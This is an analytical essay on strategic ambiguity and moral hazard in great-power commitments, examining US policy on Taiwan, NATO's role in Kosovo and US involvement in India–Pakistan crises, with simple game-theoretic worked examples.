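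### What the Taiwan Relations Act promises

The United States recognised the government in Beijing in January 1979 and acknowledged, but did not endorse, the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. Its treaty with Taiwan lapsed a year later. Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act in April 1979 to keep some protection for the island.

Under the Taiwan Relations Act, the United States supplies Taiwan with the defensive arms it needs and must maintain the capacity to resist force or coercion against Taiwan. It treats any non-peaceful attempt to settle Taiwan's future, including a boycott or embargo, as a matter of "grave concern". Chang-Liao and Fang (2021), in *The Case for Maintaining Strategic Ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait*, write that the Act requires Washington to resist. This slightly overstates the obligation, since a government can keep the capacity to fight and decide not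 to use it. If a threat arises, the president and Congress are to decide together what to do.

The Act is therefore fairly definite about weapons but leaves open whether the United States would intervene militarily. American officials have used this ambiguity to influence both sides. Beijing cannot count on the United States staying out if China attacks Taiwan, and Taipei cannot count on American help if it declares independence. Richard Bush, a former American official who dealt with Taiwan, calls this "dual deterrence".

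Most people expect American help to depend on who caused the crisis. In the earlier example where the challenger's possible gain was 180, no single probability of intervention could restrain both rivals. But suppose everyone puts the probability at 0.8 after an unprovoked attack and 0.3 after one that Taiwan provoked. The challenger attacks only if the probability is below 0.75, and the protégé provokes only if it is above 0.7, so both hold back. This works without deceiving anyone, but everyone must agree on what counts as a provocation. Washington and Taipei may see a referendum or a president's trip abroad as ordinary democratic politics, while Beijing sees a step towards independence.

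### From the missile crisis to Biden

The crisis of 1995–96 began in June 1995, when Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visited the United States after Congress had pressed the Clinton administration to admit him. China responded with missile tests near Taiwan. Later that year Joseph Nye, a senior Pentagon official, told his Chinese counterparts that the American response to an attack "would depend on the circumstances", according to Taipei Times (2019). In March 1996, just before Taiwan's first direct presidential election, China fired more missiles and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area.

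Chang-Liao and Fang favour ambiguity, but they count this crisis against it, because both sides took risks to find out how far American support went. They also cite political scientist Scott Kastner's warning that both governments had reasons to misrepresent what they thought the United States would do. Lee won the election easily. In 1998 President Clinton, who had used warships to deter Beijing, tried to restrain Taipei by saying publicly in Shanghai that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence.

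In April 2001 President George W. Bush said that the United States would do "whatever it took" to help Taiwan defend itself. His officials insisted that U.S. policy had not changed, but it was the firmest statement any president had made since 1979. In August 2002 Chen Shui-bian, Taiwan's president, said that there was one country on each side of the strait. The next year he proposed a referendum, timed to coincide with his re-election campaign, on the missiles that China had aimed at the island.

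On 9 December 2003 Bush received the Chinese premier, Wen Jiabao, at the White House. With Wen beside him, he said that Chen seemed willing to change the status quo unilaterally, "which we oppose". Chen softened the wording of the referendum but held it anyway. He narrowly won re-election in March 2004, but the referendum failed because too few people voted in it.

Bush made Taiwan a generous promise, and Chen became bolder. This is the closest case in the American record to the moral hazard that ambiguity is supposed to prevent. But Chen also had votes to win, and he might have done the same without Bush's statement. Bush's rebuke only partly restrained him. Still, Bush had no treaty to break, so he could distance himself from Chen more easily than Bethmann could from Austria in 1914.

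President Biden said four times that the United States would defend Taiwan, in August and October 2021 and in May and September 2022. His officials repeatedly said that policy had not changed. His security strategy of October 2022 returned to the formula of maintaining a capacity to resist, and Newmann points out that "we can" is weaker than "we will". The State Department removed the sentence "we do not support Taiwan independence" from its website in May 2022 and restored it a month later.

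Beijing could have believed either Biden or the staff who corrected him. If it believed Biden, his statements probably strengthened deterrence, but there is no way to check, because no attack was imminent. The statements did not visibly embolden Taiwan. Tsai Ing-wen, its president at the time, made no move to declare independence, but she was already cautious, and the corrections gave her reason to stay that way.

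### Trump, Xi and the arms package

President Trump returned to saying as little as possible about intervention. In February 2025 he declined to say whether he would stop China from taking Taiwan by force, saying he never commented on that. The same month the State Department again dropped its statement that it did not support Taiwan's independence. That December his National Security Strategy made deterring a conflict over Taiwan a priority and said that the United States did not support "any unilateral change to the status quo". A commentary in Taipei Times (2025) called the strategy's language on Taiwan elastic and warned that unclear red lines encourage a challenger to test them. The Pentagon's defence strategy of January 2026 called for a strong defence along the island chain that includes Taiwan but did not name Taiwan.

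Trump's arms sales have been less predictable. In December 2025 his administration approved an $11 billion sale, the largest ever to Taiwan. After meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Beijing in May 2026, Trump said he was holding back another package, worth about $14 billion, that includes Patriot missiles and an air defence radar system. According to NDTV's *Taiwan 'Urgently Needs' $14 Billion US Arms, Says Deal 'Up To' Trump*, he said the package could serve as a bargaining chip with China. In 1982 the Reagan administration assured Taipei that it had not agreed to consult Beijing about arms sales.

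Xi visited Washington in September and asked Trump to keep to the "correct position" of opposing Taiwanese independence, according to TimesLIVE's *Arming Taiwan an important US interest, Taipei official says after Trump-Xi summit* (2026). The American ambassador to China, David Perdue, said afterwards that policy had not changed and that the United States did not support independence. Trump said they had not talked much about Taiwan and that Xi "understands very much how I feel". He did not explain how he felt, and the White House fact sheet on the summit did not mention Taiwan directly, according to The Straits Times' *Trump and Xi didn’t ‘talk much’ about Taiwan*.

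The two men met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's foreign ministry said that Trump had repeated that the United States did not support independence. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* notes that this is the long-standing American wording, weaker than the "opposes" that Beijing wants, and that the White House had not published its own account. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, doubted that they had reached any agreement on Taiwan. According to Fakti.bg's *Expert*, he expected no decision on the $14 billion package for at least another month, and possibly not until after the G20 summit in Florida in December.

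Whether the United States says it "does not support" Taiwanese independence or "opposes" it affects both Taiwan and China. An American president who opposed independence would give Taiwan's leaders more reason to avoid it. He would also signal to Beijing that the United States would probably stay out of a war that began over a declaration of independence, and Beijing has a much broader idea than Washington of what counts as a declaration.

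Doubt about weapons also has a different effect from doubt about troops. A Taiwanese government that is unsure whether American troops would come has a reason not to provoke China. Uncertainty about whether it will get Patriot missiles mainly leaves it with a weaker air defence, which makes an attack easier. By delaying the sale, Trump has created doubt about a part of American policy that used to be fairly clear, and it is hard to see how this restrains Taiwan.

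Jacques deLisle, in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026), calls the result "unstrategic ambiguity". Newmann had used almost the same words about Biden. Persuasion's *When ambiguity is no longer strategic* adds that deliberate vagueness requires careful, unified messages, which the American government no longer sends. DeLisle advises against reading too much into passing events, and Trump's silence about using force differs little from most presidents' statements since 1979. The summits have created more confusion about what Trump might trade away than about whether he would use force.

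Taiwan's future policy is also uncertain. The chair of the opposition Kuomintang, or Nationalist party, visited Beijing in April 2026. She is one of three possible presidential candidates from the party who have recently visited China or the United States. Benson is right that Taiwan has no other protector to turn to, but a future government could seek an accommodation with China, and more Taiwanese voters may prefer that if Washington looks unreliable. The United States would then have a reason to sound more committed, much as an outside power in Zagare and Kilgour's game supports a protégé that might leave.

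### The case for a clear promise

Richard Haass and David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations made the best-known case for clarity in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2020. They argued mainly that China had become too strong and too assertive for ambiguity to deter it, and they wanted the United States to say explicitly that it would respond to any Chinese use of force against Taiwan. They thought the United States could do this while keeping its one-China policy and still refusing to support Taiwanese independence.

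Brookings' *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait* also argues that the conditions behind the original bargain have changed. Washington and Beijing worked out the present arrangements in the 1970s and early 1980s, when China was weak and the Soviet Union was their common enemy. China now has the means to use force and is no longer credibly committed to a peaceful settlement, so obscuring American resolve makes miscalculation more likely.

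Simple arithmetic supports part of this argument. In the first worked example, any probability of intervention between 0.4 and 0.7 restrained both rivals. Suppose China's growth halves the effect of American intervention, so that the challenger would lose 30 from it instead of 60 and the protégé would gain 15 instead of 30. The range that restrains both rivals then rises to between about 0.57 and 0.82. A probability of 0.5, which used to be enough, no longer deters the challenger. The outside power can also sound more committed without encouraging the protégé to be reckless, because its help is worth less to a reckless protégé.

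Benson's reasoning about very strong protectors implies that the United States has less reason to be vague now than in 1958 or 1979. In this example, the best policy is still to promise less than certain intervention, because a promised probability above 0.82 would embolden the protégé. But the numbers are invented, and a protégé that would lose its independence if a gamble failed might not provoke China even with a firm guarantee.

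Advocates of clarity also worry about how Taiwan prepares for war. RAND's *'Strategic Ambiguity' May Have U.S. and Taiwan Trapped in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) compares the situation to a game in which two players each protect themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. American officials want Taiwan to buy mines, mobile missiles and other cheap weapons that could hold off an invasion until help came. These weapons are less attractive to a government that is unsure help will come. The United States, in turn, may hesitate to commit itself to an island that has not prepared to hold out.

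### The case for staying vague

Chang-Liao and Fang think the debate about clarity focuses on the wrong threat. They consider a full invasion unlikely and expect China to rely on "gray-zone" coercion, such as cyberattacks, economic pressure, incursions by ships and aircraft, or the seizure of a small island. A promise to respond to an invasion would show China how far it could safely go, making a clear red line easier to get around than a vague one.

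Their examples do not support this very well. In 2014 President Obama said that the American treaty with Japan covered the Senkaku islands, which China also claims. China then sent more ships and aircraft to the area, but it did not take the islands. In 2012 China took control of Scarborough Shoal from the Philippines. The United States had not said whether its treaty with the Philippines covered the shoal. Chang-Liao and Fang blame Philippine mismanagement for the loss. The comparison is imperfect because Japan is also much stronger than the Philippines, but it suggests that a clear promise can prevent a seizure even if it does not stop harassment.

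The Belfer Center's *Debating U.S. Commitments to Taiwan*, which summarises a 2026 student debate at Harvard, raises the possibility that the United States could draw a hard red line at an invasion while staying vague about blockades and gray-zone operations. China might read this as permission to use any method short of invasion, but it already uses such methods under the present policy.

A better argument for ambiguity is Chang-Liao and Fang's concern that Beijing would take a guarantee as support for independence. Defense Priorities similarly argues that moving away from the one-China policy would increase the risk of an invasion. If China's leaders decided that peaceful unification had become impossible, they would have less to gain by waiting. In the example used for Germany in 1914, an expected loss of 20 from waiting raised the probability of intervention needed for deterrence from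 0.4 to 0.6. A promise that had this effect on the challenger would make war more likely if it raised the probability of intervention only from 0.5 to 0.55, but would still deter if it raised it to 0.9. The argument is therefore strongest against half-measures, including presidential remarks that officials then retract.

A president also probably could not make a firm promise. A treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and Congress repealed the Formosa Resolution in 1974. A bill of February 2021 would have authorised force in advance if China attacked, but it did not become law. Chang-Liao and Fang cite the legal scholar Patrick Hulme, who argues that a commitment to Taiwan requires the support of Congress. Without it, a pledge depends on the president who makes it, and Biden's statements in 2022 did not bind Trump in 2026. An explicit commitment might be little better than ambiguity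 if the next government can easily reverse it.

The United States would probably need bases in Japan to defend Taiwan, and Chang-Liao and Fang doubt that its allies are ready to make explicit promises. If Washington committed itself and Tokyo then declined to follow, China might become less worried than before, as Putin perhaps did when NATO members contradicted Macron in 2024.

### Provoking China and neglecting defence

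People who say that an American guarantee would create moral hazard in Taiwan may mean that Taiwan would provoke China or that it would spend too little on its own defence. The United States can discourage provocation by refusing to help if Taiwan declares independence, but underspending needs a different remedy because Taiwan could neglect its army without declaring independence.

Neglecting defence can be just as dangerous. Suppose the challenger gains 180 from a successful attack and loses 60 from a failed one. If Taiwan cannot resist on its own, the challenger attacks whenever the probability of American intervention is below 0.75. If Taiwan has an even chance of defeating the attack alone, the challenger's expected gain when the Americans stay out is only 60, and it attacks only if the probability of intervention is below 0.5. The protégé in this example provokes only when that probability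 is above 0.7. A stronger defence therefore creates a range, between 0.5 and 0.7, in which the challenger does not attack and the protégé does not provoke, provided it does not also make the protégé bolder.

The evidence is mixed on whether American ambiguity makes Taiwan spend more on defence, a plausible idea that Stanca and Porcellacchia build their model around. Taiwan's defence spending fell from around 5 percent of GDP in the early 1990s to about 2 percent in the 2000s, while American policy stayed ambiguous. Taiwan also cut military service for most new conscripts to four months from 2013. It restored a full year in 2024, and in November 2025 President Lai Ching-te proposed about $40 billion in extra defence spending over eight years, which the opposition parties in the legislature at first blocked. Chinese military pressure and American demands had both grown by then, so it is hard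 to say how much of the change came from doubt about American help. The effect of expected American help is clearer in 1958, when the Nationalists reduced their efforts to supply Quemoy because they expected American escorts.

The Taiwan National Security Survey, which National Chengchi University in Taipei runs for Duke University, asks people whether they would favour declaring independence if China would not attack in response, and if it would. A clear majority usually favour a peaceful declaration, but only a minority would accept one that led to war. Many voters would therefore like independence but hold back because of the danger. A guarantee that they trusted to prevent an attack could change what they ask of their leaders, whereas a guarantee of help after an attack would still leave them facing a war.

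Willingness to fight also depends on how a war starts. In a 2018 Taiwan Foundation for Democracy poll of about 1,200 people, some 68 percent said they would fight if China used force to impose unification, and 55 percent said they would if a declaration of independence had caused the attack.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 lowered Taiwanese expectations of American military help. In October 2021, 65 percent of respondents told the Taiwanese Public Opinion Foundation that American troops would come if China attacked. In March 2022, after the United States had stayed out of the fighting in Ukraine, about 35 percent said so. Each poll covered roughly 1,000 adults. Other polls that winter showed the share willing to fight for Taiwan rising from about 40 to 70 percent.

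This looks like the behaviour supporters of ambiguity hope for, with people more willing to defend themselves when they expect less help. But respondents had also just watched the Ukrainians resist successfully, which could explain the change by itself, and saying they would fight did not commit them to doing so. Comparing people who expect American help with people who do not would not isolate the effect of that expectation either, because those who lean towards independence also tend to trust the United States more. A better test would randomly assign respondents different information about American intentions and compare their answers.

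### Why a long peace proves little

China has not invaded Taiwan since the United States adopted its present policy in 1979. In *The Upside to Uncertainty on Taiwan* (Other News), James Steinberg, a former US deputy secretary of state, argues that uncertainty created the conditions for decades of peace and prosperity in East Asia. He was replying to the historian Sulmaan Wasif Khan, who criticises American presidents for never resolving Taiwan's status. A reviewer in the Taipei Times (2024) sided with Khan.

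For much of this period China had other reasons not to attack Taiwan. It lacked the ships to carry an army across the strait, and it wanted trade and investment from the United States and its allies. Benson, who defends ambiguity, concedes that the peace may have had nothing to do with the American commitment. Sullivan (2021), a US Air Force officer, complains that neither side of the debate bases its claims on systematic research.

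A long peace is also weaker evidence than it seems when war is unlikely in any given year. With a 2 percent risk of war each year, peace would have had about a 39 percent chance of lasting the 47 years from 1979 to 2026. With a 1 percent risk, the chance would have been about 62 percent. We cannot tell from the record whether U.S. policy has carried the 1 percent risk or the one twice as high.

The years before 1979 allow a better comparison, because the United States made a firm promise about Taiwan and a vague one about the offshore islands at the same time, with the same challenger and protégé. China shelled the islands heavily in two crises and captured one of them, but it did not attack Taiwan. This is weak evidence that clear promises deter better, because Quemoy was within range of guns on the mainland, while the Communists could not have crossed the wide strait to Taiwan against the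 Seventh Fleet. Eisenhower also chose to be vague about the islands partly because fighting there was already likely.

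## Kosovo and the India–Pakistan crises: escalation meant to bring an outsider in

Taiwan's governments, unsure of American help, have mostly avoided provoking China. In Kosovo in 1998, rebels who were also unsure of outside help attacked Serbian police partly to bring NATO in. Pakistan has sometimes tried to bring in the United States by drawing attention to the danger of nuclear war. The rebels and Pakistan were each the weaker side, and each could make intervention more likely by making the situation worse.

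### Eight years of restraint, then a revolt

Kosovo was a province of Serbia, within Yugoslavia, and most of its people were ethnic Albanians. In 1989 Slobodan Milosevic, Serbia's leader, took away the province's autonomy and removed Albanians from most government jobs. For eight years the Albanians responded with passive resistance under Ibrahim Rugova, running their own schools and clinics and refusing to pay taxes to Belgrade. In late 1997 the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) began shooting Serbian police regularly. Serbian forces struck back in February 1998 and killed about 75 people in the Drenica region.

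NATO staged practice bombing raids nearby that June. In October the American envoy Richard Holbrooke threatened actual bombing, and Milosevic accepted a ceasefire and withdrew troops. The KLA reoccupied the territory the troops had left and resumed its attacks, and Serbia resumed its campaign. At a conference in Rambouillet, France, in early 1999, the rebels signed an American draft agreement and Belgrade refused. NATO began bombing in late March. Serbian forces then drove Albanians out of the province on a huge scale, and after 11 weeks Milosevic gave up control of the province.

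The KLA was both challenger and protégé, since it started the revolt and hoped NATO would protect its people.

### What the rebels said they were doing

Kuperman's *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* makes the main argument that hope of NATO's help caused the war. He compares humanitarian intervention to an unreliable insurance policy, which pays out often enough to encourage rebellion but usually too late to protect civilians from the state's retaliation. Some leaders rebel despite the risk of retaliation because they expect a rescue. Others set out to provoke retaliation, like a car owner who arranges the theft of an over-insured car.

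Kuperman interviewed Albanian leaders in 2000 and used their answers to rule out other explanations for the rebellion. The rebels had not underestimated Serbia. Hashim Thaci, a KLA founder, admitted they knew they were endangering many lives. They also did not think a massacre was coming anyway. Rugova believed that Albanians who stayed quiet would survive, and one of the more militant leaders agreed that Serbia would accept total pacifism. Finally, the rebels did not expect to win without outside help. Albanian militants had only a few hundred weapons until 1997, and the KLA commander Emrush Xhemajli said they knew their attacks would have no military value.

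The remaining option was intervention. Xhemajli said he wanted to make the enemy "show its real face". Dugi Gorani, an Albanian negotiator at Rambouillet, recalled that every Albanian realised more civilian deaths would bring intervention nearer.

Some of Kuperman's evidence predates the revolt, which matters because people who have won a war may remember their strategy as more deliberate than it was. A 1993 press report described a plan to fight from the mountains until Western forces arrived. In 1996 the Kosovo journalist Veton Surroi warned that by devoting resources to war-torn Bosnia and ignoring peaceful Kosovo, Western governments were showing Albanians that violence worked. This is good evidence about the KLA's leaders, but weaker evidence about why thousands of ordinary people joined them.

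### Repression, and whether "moral hazard" is the right name

Critics of Kuperman's argument put more weight on Serbian repression. The dismissals and police harassment after 1989 gave Albanians a grievance, and Kuperman accepts that the Drenica killings increased support for the rebels.

Neither explanation accounts for the timing by itself. Albanians had endured the repression for eight years without an armed revolt, and none followed when American presidents threatened to intervene in Kosovo in 1992 and 1993. Ibrahim Berisha, a founder of Rugova's party, told Kuperman that Western warnings to Milosevic became more serious in 1996–97. In 1997 weapons also became easy to get from neighbouring Albania, for reasons unrelated to NATO's policy towards Kosovo. Most plausibly, the KLA gained recruits because of the repression and got guns from Albania, and its leaders started a war they could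 not win alone because they hoped for intervention.

The political scientist Robert Rauchhaus objects to the term "moral hazard" because in economics it usually requires a hidden action, such as careless driving that an insurer cannot observe. The KLA's attacks were public, so NATO could have refused to help a group that had provoked retaliation. Kosovo still fits the looser sense of the term used by writers on alliances. But Rauchhaus's objection matters when choosing a remedy, because better information would not have solved NATO's problem. According to confidential minutes of NATO's governing council, the KLA was the main initiator of violence after the October ceasefire. Western officials also said repeatedly that NATO would not become the KLA's air force. According to Kuperman, the rebels did not believe this because they expected news coverage of dead civilians to force NATO to act.

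Much of the cost also fell on people who had no say in the decision. *Interventions and Conflict Incentives* (2009) notes that rebel groups may expose civilians to excessive risks without running those risks themselves. In the first worked example, the protégé provokes only when the probability of intervention is above 0.7. If its leaders count only 20 of the 70 it stands to lose, they provoke above 0.4. The challenger attacks below 0.4, so no range of probabilities restrains both sides.

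### Why the same doubt restrained Serbia for a while

The possibility of intervention seems to have made Serbia more careful in 1998, as Kuperman argued during the fighting in a letter (Brookings, *NATO Move May Widen War*). He estimated that the fighting had killed about 700 people that year, roughly a hundredth of the rate in Bosnia in 1992. He also warned that if NATO intervened, Serbian forces would lose their main reason for restraint.

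The mass expulsions came after the bombing started, as his warning implied. Western governments claimed that Belgrade had planned them in advance, but this is still disputed. Either way, a threat to bomb restrains a government only while it can still avoid the bombing by behaving better.

Under threat from NATO, Milosevic accepted a ceasefire in October 1998 that gave up a military advantage, but he would not give up Kosovo at Rambouillet. Kuperman lists several reasons why doubt about whether NATO would intervene could encourage the rebels without fully deterring the state. Each side may have read the uncertain odds in its own favour, or each may have seen any compromise as a loss. Belgrade may also have wanted to discourage other groups from rebelling. The size of the demand probably mattered most, since the threat was the same both times.

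### Intervening at random

If an outside power never helps, the stronger side may attack because it has no intervention to fear. *Interventions and Conflict Incentives* calls this "insufficient deterrence" and proposes choosing a policy for each type of conflict. When one side would be tempted to attack if it were sure of help, and the other if it were sure no help was coming, the best policy may be to intervene at random. This is a new argument for the straddle strategy, because the aim is to reduce the harm from civil wars rather than to protect an ally. As with other straddles, the outside power may need a way to commit to the policy in advance.

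Random intervention also works only if neither rival can change the odds. Suppose the probability of a rescue is 0.3 while the province is quiet, but a massacre would raise it to 0.8. A protégé that gains 30 from a rescue and loses 70 without one would not provoke its rival at 0.3. But if provoking leads to a massacre, the probability rises to 0.8 and the protégé gains 10 on average. When outside help depends on the number of deaths, the weaker side has a reason to let its own people die. Gorani remembered a foreign diplomat telling him that Kosovo would get no permanent diplomatic presence until more than five thousand people had died.

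Kuperman proposes that outsiders refuse to help rebels unless the state's retaliation is grossly disproportionate, and that they spend much more on persuading states to satisfy peaceful groups. The spending would remove the incentive that Surroi complained about. The condition on retaliation is harder to defend, because rebels who expect help only after an atrocity may try to provoke one.

### Arming in the hope of help

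Expected intervention can also affect what happens before any fighting. *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) models a rebel group that decides in secret whether to arm. The government then makes an offer, and the group either accepts it or fights. Armed rebels expect more from a war, so they reject a low offer that unarmed rebels would accept. The government sometimes makes the low offer anyway, and war follows if the rebels are armed.

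Suppose the two sides are dividing a prize worth 1, and arms cost the rebels 0.15. If the rebels are armed, war destroys 0.4 of the prize and they have a 40 percent chance of winning what is left, so fighting is worth 0.24 to them. If they are unarmed, war destroys only 0.2, but they win just 10 percent of the time, so fighting is worth 0.08. In equilibrium, the rebels arm 29 percent of the time and the government makes the low offer 94 percent of the time. War occurs about 27 percent of the time.

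If both sides expect foreign aid that reduces the destruction by 0.1 whether or not the rebels have armed, the government has less to lose from war, so it raises its offer only when the rebels are more likely to be armed. The rebels arm 39 percent of the time, and the probability of war rises to about 31 percent. If outsiders instead raise only the armed rebels' chance of winning, from 40 to 45 percent, the probability of war falls to about 25 percent. The rebels still arm more often than they did without help, but the government makes the low offer less often, which more than offsets the extra arming.

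The combined payoff to both sides is 0.85 in all three cases. Meirowitz and colleagues conclude that most such interventions mainly redistribute the gains between the rivals. Their result also qualifies Kuperman's argument, because help that strengthens rebels can reduce the risk of war if the government expects it and offers them more.

In this model, cheaper arms usually reduce the risk of war too, which seems to conflict with what happened after 1997. But if arms cost more than the 0.16 they add to the rebels' war payoff, nobody arms and there is no war. When the price falls from just above 0.16 to just below it, the risk of war rises from zero to about 28 percent. The arrival of weapons from Albania may have pushed the price in Kosovo below a similar threshold. However, the model assumes that arming is hidden from the government, not necessarily from the outside power, so it is only a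 partial answer to Rauchhaus.

### Nuclear weapons as a way to summon help

India and Pakistan have fought over Kashmir since 1947, and both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. *Posturing for Peace?* (Narang, 2010) distinguishes three nuclear postures that regional powers adopt. A state with an assured retaliation posture, such as India, threatens to retaliate against a nuclear attack. A state with an asymmetric escalation posture threatens to use nuclear weapons first against a conventional invasion. A state with a catalytic posture hints that it may bring out its nuclear weapons, so that a stronger patron, alarmed at the prospect, will step in on its behalf.

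Pakistan had a catalytic posture until 1998, when it moved to asymmetric escalation. During a crisis over Kashmir in 1990, reports of Pakistani nuclear preparations helped persuade President George H. W. Bush to send his deputy national security adviser, Robert Gates, to calm both governments. The accuracy of those reports is still disputed, but a catalytic posture can work even if such reports are false, because the patron only has to be worried enough to act.

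Pakistan's new posture did not end its interest in bringing in outsiders. The Observer Research Foundation (2025), an Indian think tank, still describes the nuclear threats of Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, as catalytic and aimed mainly at Washington. Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, agree that the United States has been a main audience for Pakistan's signals, but they call most of these signals "noise" because Pakistan took no visible steps towards using nuclear weapons. Moeed Yusuf was Pakistan's national security adviser from 2019 to 2022, and he and Zeb consistently judge Pakistan's conduct more kindly than India's.

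### Kargil, 1999

In early 1999 Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and occupied mountain posts near Kargil that Indian troops had left for the winter. The posts overlooked the road that supplied Indian forces further north. Pakistan said the intruders were Kashmiri militants. India discovered them in May and attacked with infantry and artillery, then with aircraft.

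Pakistani accounts differ on what the planners wanted. A common reading is that they expected fear of nuclear war to make outsiders demand a quick ceasefire. This would leave Pakistan holding the heights and return Kashmir to the international agenda. They may also have relied on the new nuclear posture to stop India from striking back hard, in which case they did not need outside help to succeed.

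The danger did bring in the United States, but Washington took India's side. President Clinton's administration concluded that Pakistan had started the fighting and demanded a withdrawal. China, Pakistan's closest partner, did not support the operation. India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, ordered his air force not to cross the Line of Control. This made the fighting harder for India, which lost more than 500 soldiers in the conflict, but it made it easy for Washington to distinguish the aggressor from the defender. On 4 July Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington to ask for help. Clinton refused to mediate over Kashmir in return for a withdrawal, but Sharif agreed to pull the troops back anyway.

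Pakistan's planners could have been right that the United States would intervene and still have made a bad bet. Suppose seizing the posts is worth 40 if outsiders freeze the front line and −60 if they demand a withdrawal. Even if intervention is certain, the operation is worthwhile only if the chance of a freeze is above 0.6. Raising the danger makes outsiders more likely to act, but it can also lead them to blame the side that raised it.

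Crawford's pivotal deterrence relies on this second kind of doubt, which is about whom the outside power will favour. Such doubt seems to have helped restrain India, which risked losing American sympathy. It failed to restrain Pakistan before the operation, probably because Pakistan's planners were too confident that outsiders would want a ceasefire above all.

### Two governments playing to Washington

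In December 2001 gunmen attacked India's parliament. India blamed Pakistan and mobilised nearly 800,000 troops. Yusuf and Zeb describe the stand-off that followed as a competition to win over the United States. India threatened war partly so that Washington would press Pakistan to act against militants. Pakistan warned that an Indian attack would make it harder to support the American campaign in Afghanistan. Pakistan also tested three types of nuclear-capable missile within four days in May 2002.

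The United States got General Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's ruler, to crack down on militant groups, and got India to call off its planned attacks. After the Mumbai attacks of 2008, which killed 174 people, India again held back while the United States pressed Pakistan. Pakistan made no explicit nuclear threats in that crisis. Yusuf and Zeb suggest that its leaders feared too many threats would push the Americans decisively towards India.

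India and Pakistan both needed American support in these crises and could lose it by escalating. That gave them a reason for caution, but they also had a reason to make the crisis look dangerous, because danger could bring the United States in. Each therefore had to sound willing to fight without starting the fighting.

American policy later leaned further towards India. After an attack on an Indian army camp in 2016, India said it had raided militant bases across the Line of Control, and US officials hinted that it had a right to do so. In 2019 a bomber killed some 40 Indian paramilitary police, and John Bolton, the US national security adviser, reportedly supported India's right to self-defence. India bombed a site inside Pakistan, and American officials urged Pakistan not to respond. Pakistan responded anyway, without telling the United States first. The Americans pushed hard for calm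 only after the two air forces had clashed and India had threatened to fire missiles.

Yusuf and Zeb think this tolerance emboldened India. That is plausible, but Prime Minister Narendra Modi was also campaigning for re-election in 2019, and Indian voters wanted a response. The clearer change was in Pakistan, which had less reason to hold back for Washington's sake once it doubted that Washington would be fair.

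### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 25 April President Trump said the two countries would "get it figured out one way or the other". India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir on 7 May, and Pakistan appears to have shot down several Indian aircraft. On 8 May, as both sides used drones, Vice President J. D. Vance said the war was "fundamentally none of our business".

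Within about a day Vance phoned Modi and warned of a high probability of dramatic escalation. On the night of 9–10 May India hit several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan, which is close to the body that controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan attacked Indian military targets with missiles and drones. Pakistan's prime minister reportedly called a meeting of that body, but his defence minister denied it. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, spoke to both governments during the morning, and senior officers of the two armies agreed on a ceasefire over their hotline that afternoon.

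Trump announced the ceasefire at about 5:25 p.m. Indian time, crediting American mediation. India announced it 35 minutes later without mentioning the United States, according to the timeline in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty 2026). The two accounts differ less than they appear to, because the Americans relayed the offer and Indian and Pakistani military officers made the agreement. Rubio reportedly told India that Pakistan would accept a ceasefire, and India's foreign minister replied that the proposal had to come through the military hotline.

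The United States' hands-off stance probably did not cause India's first strikes. India had responded with force in 2016 and 2019, and most observers expected it to do so again. Trump's remark may have made a larger operation look safer, as Yusuf and Zeb argue, but they offer no direct evidence of how Indian leaders interpreted it.

It is also unclear whether Pakistan deliberately alarmed Washington. Vance called Modi because of new intelligence that American officials have not described. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) points out that the call came before the attack on Nur Khan and any reports of a nuclear meeting, so neither can have prompted it. The Americans might have seen preparations to launch conventional missiles, or a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear forces. In some earlier crises, Pakistan seems to have changed its nuclear readiness mainly so that the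 Americans would notice, but Yusuf and Zeb found no significant nuclear signalling in May 2025.

### When the outsider is a safety net

McClafferty interviewed 30 former officials, officers and other experts from India and Pakistan. She concludes that both sides thought they could control the escalation, which made them more willing to take risks with conventional weapons. Expecting the United States to eventually stop the fighting could add to that confidence, even if it favoured neither side.

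Suppose each government gains 20 from an exchange of strikes that stays limited, because it looks strong at home, but loses 200 if the fighting gets out of control. With a 20 percent chance of losing control, the exchange is worth −24 on average to each government. If both expect an outsider to step in and reduce that chance to 5 percent, it is worth 9. In this example, real doubt about whether the outsider would step in would restrain both governments.

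Vance's statement should have created that doubt, but the fighting continued. Washington had stepped in during every serious crisis since 1999, so both governments had reason to think it would do so again once the danger was great enough. NATO had the same problem when it told the KLA not to expect its help. If rivals believe an outsider will intervene only when it is frightened, its announcement that it will stay out gives the weaker rival a reason to escalate until the outsider is frightened enough to act.

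Whatever its leaders privately believe, India has an interest in denying that American pressure ended the fighting, because admitting it would suggest to Pakistan that raising alarm brings such pressure. Trump has made the denial harder to sustain. In his 2026 State of the Union address, he said that without American efforts the conflict "would have been a nuclear war", as *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (2026) recounts.

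## What alliance data and experiments show about vague commitments

Famous crises are a biased sample because historians write mostly about the times when deterrence failed or nearly did. A government that quietly drops its plans after hearing a promise to help its target leaves little trace. Political scientists try to correct for this by taking every year in which one state could have threatened another and comparing how often disputes began with and without an alliance. But this comparison does not show which of the years without disputes would have been peaceful even without an alliance.

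Outside powers also do not choose vague wording at random, so comparing clash rates under vague and firm promises can mislead. Suppose the yearly risk of a clash is 10 percent in dangerous rivalries and 2 percent in calm ones, and that a vague promise halves the risk while a firm one has no effect. If outside powers are vague in the dangerous rivalries and firm in the calm ones, clashes will occur in 5 percent of the years under vague promises and 2 percent of the years under firm ones. Vague promises would then look two and a half times as dangerous as firm ones, even though only the vague ones reduce the risk.

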